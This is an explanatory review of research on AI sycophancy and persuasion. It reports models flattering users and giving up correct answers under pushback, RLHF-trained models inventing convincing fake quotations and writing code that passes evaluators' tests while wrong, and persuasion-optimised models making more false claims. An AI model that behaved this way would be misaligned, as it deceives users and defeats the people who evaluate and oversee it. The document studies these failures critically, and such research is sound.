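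Calculating a separate λ for every prompt would take too much computation, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a version with one λ for all prompts with false beliefs. It keeps sycophancy at its starting level on average, though not on each prompt. Both versions need a way to detect agreement, such as a language model acting as judge or a simple classifier that reads the policy's internal activations. Training will tend to reinforce any agreement the detector misses, because it goes unpenalised. For example, an answer can support a belief through a selective choice of facts without saying "you're right".

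The developer also has to know which beliefs are false. A penalty on every prompt would discourage agreement with users who are right, so this method requires some of the information missing from the preference reward. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their penalty, but they cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who reduced sycophancy by subtracting an agreement signal from the reward in best-of-N selection. It is still unknown how much of RLHF's benefit remains after such a correction.

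### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions two days later, and on 28 April it began replacing the update with an earlier version.

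OpenAI explained the failure in two posts. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, published on 29 April, said that the company had given too much weight to short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May, said that the update had added a reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how memory was used, and included fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

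According to the theorem, the change in sycophancy under weak optimisation is proportional to the covariance between agreement and reward. When a developer adds two rewards together, their covariances with agreement also add. If the main reward mildly favours correction and user ratings favour agreement more strongly, the combined reward favours agreement. This is a plausible reading of OpenAI's account, but OpenAI did not publish the weights or covariances needed to confirm it.

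OpenAI didn't catch the problem in testing before release. Its automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version in a live comparison liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because of the positive signals from users and later called that the wrong decision. The live comparison was unlikely to reveal sycophancy because it measured whether users liked the model, which was much the same thing the new reward measured.

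OpenAI and Anthropic both have written rules against sycophancy. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, prohibits flattering users and changing the facts of an answer to suit the phrasing of a question. The constitution Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 also rules out flattery, along with deliberately vague answers meant to placate people.

Most of the available figures on sycophancy come from developers. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI scored answers for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward in training, which is close to penalizing agreement. In the model's system card, OpenAI reports sycophancy scores of 0.145 for GPT-4o, 0.052 for GPT-5's main model and 0.040 for the reasoning version, where lower is better. In early measurements on live traffic, it found 69% less sycophancy among free users and 75% less among paying users than with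 GPT-4o. OpenAI designed the test and trained against a similar score, so these figures mainly show that it could reduce sycophancy as it defined it.

Sycophancy can also come from the context a model is given after training, and changing the reward does not remove this source. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models prompts designed to invite inappropriate agreement with a particular user. Placing that user's profile directly before the question raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points. Earlier conversation with a different user's persona also raised it, while long stretches of neutral analytical text lowered it slightly. OpenAI had also seen cases in which ChatGPT's memory made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad increase.

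### When users want to hear that they are right

User ratings will continue to favour agreement if people value answers that take their side. Myra Cheng and colleagues tested this in a study that *Science* published in March 2026. According to WTOP News' *AI is giving bad advice to flatter its users* (2026), they examined 11 leading AI systems and found that these affirmed users' actions 49% more often than other people did. This is a relative figure, so if people had affirmed 40% of the actions, the systems would have affirmed about 60%.

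One comparison of AI and human answers used posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. In one post, a user had left rubbish hanging from a branch in a park with no bins. ChatGPT blamed the park and praised the user for looking for a bin, while a popular human answer pointed out that the park expected visitors to take their rubbish home. Strangers on such a forum may be harsher than the user's friends, so their verdicts are only a point of comparison. But the systems also affirmed deception and illegal conduct, which are harder to excuse as matters of taste.

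The researchers also observed about 2,400 people as they discussed conflicts in their own lives with a chatbot. Those who talked to an over-affirming version became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, but they trusted and preferred the chatbot that took their side. A developer who trains on their ratings would therefore reward harmful over-affirmation.

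Making the chatbot's tone more neutral while keeping the content the same made no difference. Cheng's co-author Cinoo Lee concluded that the effect depends on what the system tells people about their actions. Removing compliments and exclamation marks may therefore make a model sound more sober without making it less sycophantic.

### Giving way and changing one's mind

In November 2026, UNESCO and University College London presented a report on AI and climate science at the COP31 climate conference. allAfrica's *AI Gets Climate Science Right* (2026) says that in the main experiment, researchers challenged correct answers from 15 models, first with simple disagreement and then with claims of expertise and fabricated evidence. Every model gave way on some answers, and some models agreed, for example, that carbon dioxide is not the main driver of climate change. Das (2026) reports in *AI models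 abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back* that accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points overall under sustained pressure.

About eight in ten of the answers that changed did so at the first sign of disagreement. Hindustan Times' *Most AI models abandon climate facts at 1st sign of user pushback* says that models pivoted "eight times out of 10", which is easy to misread as a share of all answers. The effect across all answers is smaller. If the changed answers account for the whole loss of accuracy, the first mild objection lowered accuracy by about 25 to 28 points.

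A change of answer is not always a failure, because users are sometimes right. How far an objection should move a model depends on how much likelier the objection is if the answer is wrong:

odds that the answer is right, after the objection = odds before × P(objection | right) / P(objection | wrong)

Suppose a model's answer has a 90% chance of being right, and users object to wrong answers three times as often as to right ones. If a user objects, the odds that the answer is right fall from 9:1 to 3:1, or a 75% chance. The model should keep its answer but express a little more doubt or check again. A sound argument or a genuine source can justify a much larger change, because users are far less likely to find one against a correct answer.

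By this standard, the early concessions in the UNESCO study are the most worrying, because "I don't think that's right" is very weak evidence against a textbook fact about the climate. Fabricated evidence is a harder case. A model without access to the sources may be unable to tell it from real evidence, so some loss of confidence would be reasonable.

Many measurements of sycophancy count changes towards right and wrong answers together. The Indian Express' *Why AI chatbots change their answers when you ask ‘Are you sure?’* cites such a figure from *SycEval* (2025), by Fanous and colleagues, in which GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro changed their answers nearly 60% of the time when users challenged them. The models changed towards a right answer in 43.5% of all cases, after challenges that supplied that answer, and towards a wrong one in 14.7%.

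A model that adopts whatever answer the user proposes will improve whenever the user is right, so the improvement doesn't prove the models were weighing the evidence. *Not One Belief* (2026), a study of short factual answers, helps distinguish the two because some of its challenges proposed no alternative answer. These challenges made models abandon correct answers but did not lead them to correct wrong ones. If the models had really reconsidered the question, they should have fixed at least some of their errors. When a user did propose an answer, that answer accounted for almost all of the effect.

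Longer arguments can sway models more, even when the arguments are wrong. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) compared three ways of presenting a wrong suggestion. Two of them reduced average performance by 11% and 7% relative to the models' normal results. The third, a wrong solution with reasoning written by another model, reduced it by 34%. DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 Plus were among the best performers without interference but were highly vulnerable to the written justifications, while Gemini 3 Flash held up best. Models should respond to arguments, but these contained errors, and the stronger models could often solve the same exercises without them.

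A model can also fail to correct the user without saying anything false. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) found that models responding to false statements in English, German, Chinese, Hindi and Yoruba often obscured their corrections with affirmative phrases and indirect wording. In an experiment with 300 crowdworkers, the structure and phrasing of a correction affected how well it changed people's beliefs. An answer to the question about muscle might open with "That's a great observation, and you're right that your body changes when you stop training", and explain only three sentences later that muscle and fat are different tissues. A grader looking for the correct fact would pass this answer, but the user might stop reading before the correction.

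## When training makes wrong answers harder to detect

A careful reader can see that an answer is long and can often tell that it is flattering, but has no similar way to notice that errors have become harder to find. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained small models on two tasks and had people judge answers from before and after training. People approved a larger share of the answers given after training, although the models had hardly become more accurate. Other researchers have since found serious flaws in part of the experiment, so its results need careful reading.

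### More approval, the same accuracy

The first task came from QuALITY, a set of reading comprehension questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens. Wen and colleagues kept only the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one for each question, and a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model had to choose one and argue for it. The second task came from APPS, a set of programming problems with an average of 34 automatic tests each. A DeepSeek model of the same size wrote a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed every test.

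Both tasks have known answers, but the main training runs did not reward the model for reaching them. On the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, a task-specific one trained on people's judgements of arguments about such questions and a general one trained on Chatbot Arena votes. On the programming task, the model earned a reward of 1 if its program passed the two easiest tests and 0 otherwise. This imitated human evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study. The reward's correlation with human verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 between one person's verdicts and another's and higher than the 0.49 between human verdicts and actual correctness.

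The researchers then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python to judge the models' answers. The readers had three minutes per question and could see the passage, while the students had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. Evaluators earned more for correct judgements and did not know which version of a model had produced an answer.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
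|---|---|---|---|
| Change in answers approved, in points | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Evaluators' accuracy before training | 57.1% | 59.2% | 68.7% |
| Evaluators' accuracy after training | 41.5% | 51.8% | 54.3% |
| False positive rate before training | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| False positive rate after training | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |

The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted as right. On reading questions, it rose by 24.1 percentage points after training with the task-specific reward and 23.5 with the general reward. In programming, it rose by 18.3. Wen and colleagues calculated the rate only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Each reading question had two options, so the model chose the same wrong answer both times, and only its argument for that answer changed.

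Carelessness does not explain why evaluators made more errors after training. They used the full three minutes for both versions of the reading model, and they spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. The increase was not limited to a few gullible people either, since between 71% and 90% of evaluators made more errors, depending on the setting.

In another experiment, the researchers rewarded the models for actual correctness. Accuracy went up, and acceptance of wrong answers rose much less than before. On the reading task, the explanations remained unconvincing and evaluators often said they were unsure. This suggests that the choice of reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, made the errors more convincing.

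### What changed in the wrong answers

Both versions of the reading model invented evidence, but the later version's was more believable. On a question about the effect of redirecting funds to open-access journals, the earlier version defended the wrong option with loose general reasoning. The later version defended the same option with what looked like quotations from the passage, including economic studies and dollar amounts. The evaluator cited the statistics as a reason to agree.

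The arguments also became more consistent. The earlier version sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other, which alerted evaluators to the problem. After training, arguments for wrong options more often defended the same option throughout, and their causal errors were subtler.

In programming, wrong programs from the earlier version typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, while those from the later version could pass all of an evaluator's three to five tests. In one case, such a program passed only 26.8% of the official tests, while the earlier version's program passed 58.3% of them but failed the evaluator's first test. This is close to what training rewarded, since programs were rewarded for passing easy tests and people write easy tests.

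The later programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow, so evaluators who could not follow the logic had to rely on their tests. The programs also contained fewer of the mistakes that evaluators looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the wrong programs from the model's internal activations. Earlier researchers had used a simple classifier, called a probe, on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code when a trigger appeared. The probe ranked a flawed program above a sound one 99.3% of the time. On the model trained with RLHF, a similar probe did little better than guessing. A method that detects deliberately trained flaws may therefore miss errors that ordinary training has made convincing.

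### The missing stories

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, tried to build on the experiment and found problems in its code. During training on the reading task, the reward models scored each argument without receiving the story. The code cut the story to fit a limit of about 480 tokens, so the policy received only the opening. GPT-4o judged that 86–88% of the shortened stories lacked the information needed to answer the question.

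The policy could therefore rarely work out the right answer, and the reward model could not recognise one. The accuracy figures fit this account. With the general reward, the original model scored about 52% before training and 50% after, about what guessing between two options would give. When Chandna and colleagues reran the training, their models chose the same letter about 98% of the time. The models could improve their reward only by arguing better for whichever answer they had chosen.

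Chandna and colleagues then gave the full story to both the policy and the general reward model. To do this, they had to switch to Llama 3.1 8B, which accepts longer texts, and they also had the model reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model and prompts but withheld the full story, accuracy stayed near chance, but unlike in the original set-up, it did not fall as the reward rose.

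Wen and colleagues replied that they had deliberately limited the reward model's information to imitate people who have no time to check a long text. That is a reasonable situation to study, but their paper presented the pipeline as standard RLHF. Chandna and colleagues object that the paper never mentions the missing passage. This is slightly too strong, because an appendix table lists the training inputs without it. Still, few readers would have inferred from that table that the model usually lacked the information to determine the answer.

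The human results still stand. Evaluators who had the passage accepted many more wrong answers after the model was trained. But the reading experiment shows only that a policy that cannot find the truth, trained against a judge that cannot check it, learns to write more convincing arguments. This is narrower than the paper's title suggests, because it does not show that RLHF has this effect when both the policy and the judge have the information they need.

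This criticism applies less to the programming result. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, and the token limit may itself have encouraged dense code. Chandna and colleagues did not test whether removing these limits would change the result.

The corrected reading experiment measured the model's accuracy but not people's judgements, so it doesn't show whether the remaining wrong answers became more convincing. If the false positive rate had still risen from 46.7% to 70.2%, as it did in the original experiment, readers would have accepted a wrong answer on about 24% of questions before training (0.51 × 46.7%) and 20% after it (0.28 × 70.2%). They would have been misled slightly less often, even though each remaining error would have been much harder to catch.

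We therefore don't yet know whether later models show the effect. Llama 3.1, released in 2024, is the newest model in this dispute, and neither group had people judge its answers. Both groups worked with models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, so we can infer little from the size of the effect about the leading systems of 2026. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. They add that this has already happened in deployed products trained on feedback from users, which is a different signal from the judgements of paid annotators. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 fits that description.

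### Why explanations convince readers

The tactics in these experiments work only if readers respond to how an answer is presented as well as to whether it is right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues tested this without training any model. Participants read answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o and estimated the probability that each was correct.

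The researchers used the AUC to measure how well these estimates separated right answers from wrong ones. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The models' internal probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78. Estimates by people who read the models' ordinary explanations scored only about 0.59 to 0.60, so the explanations conveyed little of the information in those probabilities.

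In a second experiment, 179 people saw answers in nine versions, which combined three levels of stated confidence (sure, somewhat sure or not sure) with a long explanation, a short one or none. Depending on the model, the median length was 64 to 115 words for long explanations and 24 to 34 for short ones. The statement of confidence alone had a median length of 9 words.

Readers were more confident when the model expressed more certainty or gave a longer explanation, but they did not become better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare statements, with moderate evidence of no real difference between the two. Steyvers and colleagues conclude that readers treated length as a sign of accuracy.

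An explanation can mislead for reasons other than its length, as in the fact-checking experiment by Si and colleagues, which had only 16 people per condition. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment with 308 people. Each person answered eight difficult questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. For each question, they saw an answer from a fictional assistant called Theta, which was wrong half the time. The answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

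| | Neither | Explanation | Sources | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readers' accuracy when Theta was right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Readers' accuracy when Theta was wrong | 21.8% | 17.2% | 31.8% | 23.1% |
| Rating of the justification when Theta was right (1–7) | 2.58 | 5.52 | 4.45 | 5.99 |
| Rating of the justification when Theta was wrong (1–7) | 2.81 | 5.51 | 3.90 | 5.44 |

Accuracy on wrong answers is low partly because the questions chosen were hard. Fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered each one correctly without help. The comparison between columns is more informative. Adding an explanation raised acceptance of right answers by 11 points and of wrong answers by 4.6 points.

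An explanation raised the rating of the justification by almost three points whether Theta was right or wrong, to nearly identical averages of 5.52 and 5.51. A reward model trained on these ratings would learn to score explanations highly but almost nothing about whether answers are true. The policy could then get the extra reward by adding an explanation to every answer, including answers to questions it could not answer correctly.

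Suppose a developer instead rewards a model whenever a reader accepts its answer, and let a be the share of its answers that are right. The average reward is

a · P(reader accepts | right) + (1 − a) · P(reader accepts | wrong)

Greater accuracy raises this average if readers accept right answers more often than wrong ones. Anything that makes readers more likely to accept wrong answers also raises it. A reward for acceptance could even discourage useful evidence. Adding sources to an explanation raised acceptance by 1.7 points when Theta was right and lowered it by 5.9 points when Theta was wrong. If those figures held generally, sources would reduce the average reward of any model that was right less than about 78% of the time. The exact threshold is unreliable because it depends on small differences in one experiment, but a reward for acceptance clearly does not encourage a model to help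 readers find its mistakes.

### What helped readers reject wrong answers

Sources were the most useful aid that Kim and colleagues tested. Adding them to answers without an explanation lowered readers' agreement with wrong answers from 78.2% to 68.2% and raised agreement with right ones. Sources helped less in answers with an explanation, where readers' accuracy on wrong answers was only slightly higher than with neither sources nor an explanation.

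Whether to add an explanation to the sources depends on how often the system is right. Theta was right 50% of the time, and at that rate readers did slightly better with sources alone. If readers behaved the same way with a more accurate system, they would do better with the explanation added once the system was right more than about 57% of the time. The explanation would still cause them to miss more of the system's errors, but it would also keep them from rejecting many correct answers.

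Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link to a source. When Theta was wrong, even people who opened at least one link answered correctly only 37.0% of the time, against 24.2% for those who had links but opened none. Some of that gap may exist because more careful people chose to click. The links led to real, relevant pages that were generally accurate, but Kim and colleagues warn that poor or broken links might make an answer look trustworthy without helping anyone check it.

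Contradictions also helped readers spot wrong answers. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers were inconsistent. One said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which would put the share at about half. Readers agreed with inconsistent explanations 69.7% of the time and with consistent ones 83.3% of the time. With only three such cases, some of the difference may come from the questions. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, arguments for wrong answers became more consistent after RLHF, so training for approval can remove a sign that readers use to spot errors.

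Another approach is to show the case against an answer as well as the case for it. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, asked high-school graduates to judge DeepSeek R1's answers to problems from a demanding Indian engineering entrance exam. Half the answers were wrong, and the participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. The last column below is calculated from the participants' reported accuracy and how often they accepted right answers.

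| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| An argument for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

Participants accepted wrong answers least often when they saw arguments for and against, but the evidence is weak. The 25 participants in each condition made about 100 judgements of wrong answers in total, so the six-point difference from showing only the answer could easily be due to chance. Overall accuracy was 60.4%, the same as with the model's full reasoning.

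Palod and colleagues focus on a different measure, false trust, which is the share of accepted answers that are wrong. They write that full reasoning and one-sided arguments raised false trust above the baseline, but in their figures it was highest for the bare answer, at 47.3%. One-sided arguments led readers to accept more wrong answers but also many more right ones, so false trust was lower, at 43.9%. Because false trust can fall while errors become harder to detect, the false positive rate is the better measure here.

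Readers also judged answers better when the wording matched the model's internal confidence. Steyvers and colleagues reanalyzed their second experiment, keeping only the cases in which the explanation used "not sure" when the model's internal confidence was low and "sure" when it was high. In these cases, readers' estimates were closer to the model's real accuracy and separated right answers from wrong ones better than estimates based on ordinary explanations. The researchers did not test a system that adjusted its wording as it answered.

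Matching the wording to the model's confidence improved people's estimates but not their answers, because most of them did not know enough about the subject to find a better answer. In the multiple-choice experiments, people also had to choose an answer, and they kept the model's choice 82% of the time. When they changed it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions.

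## What makes AI-written text persuasive

The readers in those experiments judged answers that were either right or wrong. Many political questions have no agreed correct answer, so researchers measure how much a text changes people's opinions. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, a study of 76,977 UK adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. They found that models changed minds mainly by making many factual claims, and that methods for making models more persuasive usually made those claims less accurate.

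Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with a model instructed to argue for one side, and rated it again. The persuasive effect is the difference between their final ratings and those of a control group that had no such conversation. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. A conversation with GPT-4o moved opinions 41% more than a 200-word message from the same model, and roughly two-fifths of the conversation's effect remained a month later.

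### Training a model to persuade

Hackenburg and colleagues tried two ways of making models more persuasive. One was fine-tuning them to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. The other was best-of-N selection, using a reward model trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a participant's opinion would change. At each turn, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted change.

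The table shows the results for two open Llama models, one with 8 billion parameters and one with 405 billion.

| | Change in persuasive effect, in points | Change in share of claims that were accurate, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations | +0.26 (not significant) | +4.89 |
| Selecting replies with the reward model | +2.32 | −2.22 |

Fine-tuning improved accuracy but had no clear effect on persuasion. Using a reward model to select among drafts made the models more persuasive and less accurate. The reward depended on how likely a reply was to change the participant's opinion, and neither favoured nor penalised false claims. Selection raised the smaller Llama model's effect from about 6 points to 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a much larger commercial model. Commercial models gained only 0.63 points on average, perhaps because their drafts were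 too similar to give the reward model much choice.

Companies' own training made a larger difference. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. The researchers could not see what OpenAI had changed. For comparison, they estimate that using ten times as much computing power in pretraining would add 1.6 points of persuasion.

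### Counting the claims

The researchers also varied the instructions. In some prompts, they told the model to tell stories, appeal to the participant's moral values or listen before arguing. In a basic prompt, they told it only to be as persuasive as possible. An "information" prompt, with instructions to concentrate on facts and evidence, worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points compared with 8.3 for the basic prompt. Giving the model personal details about the participant added less than half a point.

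To explain this, Hackenburg and colleagues measured information density, the number of fact-checkable claims a model made per conversation. "Rents in Leeds rose by 8% last year" would count as a claim, but "renting should be fairer" would not. GPT-4o extracted the claims, and a version with web search scored each one's accuracy from 0 to 100. Claims scoring above 50 counted as accurate. Two professional fact-checkers also extracted and scored the claims in 198 messages. Their results correlated with the automated ones at 0.87 for the number of claims and 0.84 for accuracy.

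Across the eight prompts, each additional claim was associated with 0.3 points more persuasion. The researchers estimated that information density could explain 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all combinations of model, training, prompt and personalisation, and 75% among models that had been through a company's own chat training. These percentages describe differences between versions of the chatbot. Many other factors affected whether an individual participant changed their mind.

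The information prompt does not make every model more persuasive. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested it in two experiments with 19,145 people and found no overall gain over a plain instruction to persuade. The experiments measured the change in the share of people who took the chatbot's side. The prompt cut this effect from 20.4 percentage points to 11.0 for GPT-5, but the effect was slightly larger with the prompt for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

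In a sample of 4,790 conversations, Chen and colleagues found no association between opinion change and the use of sources and numbers. Calls to action, such as asking the participant to sign a petition, had the strongest association, but a model may suggest a petition because the participant already seems convinced. The researchers also rated how prominent each strategy was instead of counting claims. Their analysis therefore doesn't refute the finding on information density, but it does make it unlikely that adding facts reliably persuades people.

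### More claims, more errors

Overall, 81% of the claims that Hackenburg and colleagues checked were accurate. The information prompt lowered that share for the most persuasive models:

| | Accurate claims, information prompt | Accurate claims, other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 62% | 78% |
| GPT-4.5, second experiment | 56% | 70% |
| GPT-4.5, third experiment | 72% | 82% |

GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation with the information prompt and fewer than 10 with the others. If we apply the accuracy percentages to 25 and 10 claims, participants read about 16 accurate and 9 inaccurate claims with the information prompt, compared with 8 and 2 with the others. That is about twice as much true information and more than four times as much false information. Checking the claims during the conversation would have been impractical, since 25 claims in nine minutes leave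 about 20 seconds to read, check and reply to each.

The false claims were probably a by-product, not the cause, of the greater persuasion. When the researchers told the largest Llama model to use fabricated information, it became no more persuasive. That test was weak, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 points. But the number of inaccurate claims also did not predict greater persuasion across all the conditions, once the analysis accounted for the total number of claims. The false claims may have appeared because a model pushed to supply more facts runs out of those it can state accurately.

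### Holding the AI to human speed

A second study led by Hackenburg found more direct evidence that the volume of text matters. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with human persuaders. The AI systems used the information prompt, and participants did not know whether they were writing to a person or an AI.

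| Human persuaders | Their effect on opinions, in points | AI's advantage, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 randomly recruited people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them returned for two four-hour coaching sessions. They could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. After coaching, their persuasive effect was 9.7 points, not significantly larger than before, and the AI's effect in the same experiment was still 4.1 points larger than theirs.

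The researchers then limited the AI's output. In the first experiment, the debaters had written 54 words per message and taken about 95 seconds over each, while the AI had written 294 words almost instantly. The limited version had targets of 51 words and 92 seconds per message. A delay was easy to impose, but the models followed the word limit only loosely, so the researchers reset the length they asked for each day:

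ℓ = (E − pM) / (1 − p)

Here E is the target average, M is the average length so far, and p is the share of the planned conversations already collected. For example, if messages had averaged 57 words at the halfway point, the next prompt would specify 45 words to bring the average back to 51. The final average was 55.

With these limits, the AI's advantage over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0 (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). It was still about as persuasive as a well-prepared champion debater, so short messages were not harmless. The number of claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Participants' ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points out of 100, and their ratings of how well it understood them fell by about 7.

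The researchers limited the AI's message length and speed together, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. Slower replies may have given participants more time to think of objections. The number of claims also doesn't fully explain persuasiveness. Coaching raised the debaters' count by 1.6 claims per conversation, or 54%, which implies that they made only four or five claims after coaching. The limited AI made more than twice as many and was no more persuasive.

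Even so, across the 13 groups of human and AI persuaders in the first two experiments, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in average persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. If participants had discounted the false claims, the number of accurate claims should have been the better predictor. With 13 groups and two closely related counts, that comparison is weak evidence on its own. However, participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up also had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate.

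The AI was also better at persuading people to donate money. In the last experiment, participants talked with Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for Save the Children for seven years. Participants could then donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with an unrelated conversation, the AI increased the average donation by 21 pence, and the canvassers increased it by 7 pence. The researchers did not test a limited AI on donations, so it is unclear whether volume explains this result.

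Most of the effects faded. In the opinion experiments, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later. The effect on willingness to donate was no longer detectable after four and a half months.

### Changing minds with true information

An AI answer can change someone's mind legitimately. People who learn relevant facts should sometimes change their view, and many facts may justify a larger change than one. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) offers evidence that AI can persuade in this way. In two experiments with 2,193 American adults who believed a conspiracy theory, a GPT model presented evidence against the belief. The researchers removed possible causes of the persuasive effect one at a time.

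Participants still became less convinced of the theory when the AI was told to inform rather than persuade, when its replies were about half as long, and when it sent a single message instead of holding a conversation. The effect shrank substantially only when the AI was told to persuade without facts or arguments. These results are compatible with those from the limited AI in the debating study, where messages were about four-fifths shorter and arrived more slowly. Costello and colleagues also had only about 130 people in most conditions of the first experiment, which they designed to detect a halving of the effect, so they could have missed a smaller loss from shorter replies.

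The same ability can also convince people of false claims. Hackenburg and colleagues cite another experiment by Costello's group in which language models persuaded people to adopt conspiracy beliefs. Participants in the debating study could not tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, so the fact that they changed their minds is poor evidence that they learned something true. Even twenty true claims in favour of a policy can mislead a reader if the model leaves out the best argument against it.

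### Telling people what the chatbot is for

Knowing a model's purpose can also affect how people read its claims. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 UK adults talk with a chatbot that used the information prompt, which also tells the model to hide its goal of persuading the user. The chatbot moved opinions by 12.6 points when participants received no notice and by 13.1 points when a label identified it as an AI. When a notice also revealed its goal and quoted its instructions, the effect fell to 6.3 points.

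The chatbot had no information about which notice a participant had seen, so the difference came from the participants. Those who knew the chatbot's purpose looked harder for flaws and thought of more counterarguments. The AI label alone probably made no difference because at least 98% of participants in every group recognised they were talking to an AI. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required providers to make sure people know they are talking to an AI, but it does not require the fuller notice that worked in this study.

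Costello and colleagues also told one group that the AI would try to change their minds, but found no clear drop in its effect on conspiracy beliefs. Their experiment was large enough that it would probably have detected the effect falling by half. The notices differed, because Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also showed participants the instruction to conceal the goal, which may have caused much of the distrust. The topics also differed, and knowing the AI's aim may weaken a one-sided case for a policy more than it weakens evidence against a conspiracy theory. Neither experiment tested these explanations, and a fall in persuasion doesn't show that people became better at rejecting false claims.

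### From campaigning to ordinary answers

Most people who ask a chatbot a question are not talking to a model secretly instructed to change their political views. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) looked for persuasive techniques in more ordinary conversations. They took questions from Reddit posts about marketing, politics, mental health and everyday explanations, and had five language models answer a simulated user. One of the five, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then labelled every reply, including its own, using a list of 40 techniques.

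Poungpeth and colleagues found at least one persuasive technique in all but three of 7,657 replies that AI models wrote without being told to persuade, compared with 63.4% of 372 popular human comments on the same posts. The most common technique was logical appeal, which appeared in 68.9% of the models' replies and 22.6% of the human comments. This definition of persuasion is very broad, since a clear explanation of why bread rises could count as a logical appeal. The researchers accept that a reply can use such a technique without being persuasive, and because their users were simulated, they could not measure whether anyone's beliefs changed.

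Framing, which presents facts in a way that favours one reading, became 18.4 points more common when models were instructed to persuade. Techniques that encourage the user to reflect fell from about 21% of replies to 3.7%. Results from models told to persuade may therefore overstate how one-sided ordinary answers are.

The political topics are another reason for caution, because changing someone's opinion on housing policy is different from convincing them of a wrong date or drug dose, which they could look up. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) also rewarded a model for changing opinions, whereas ordinary developers usually reward models for answers that people prefer.

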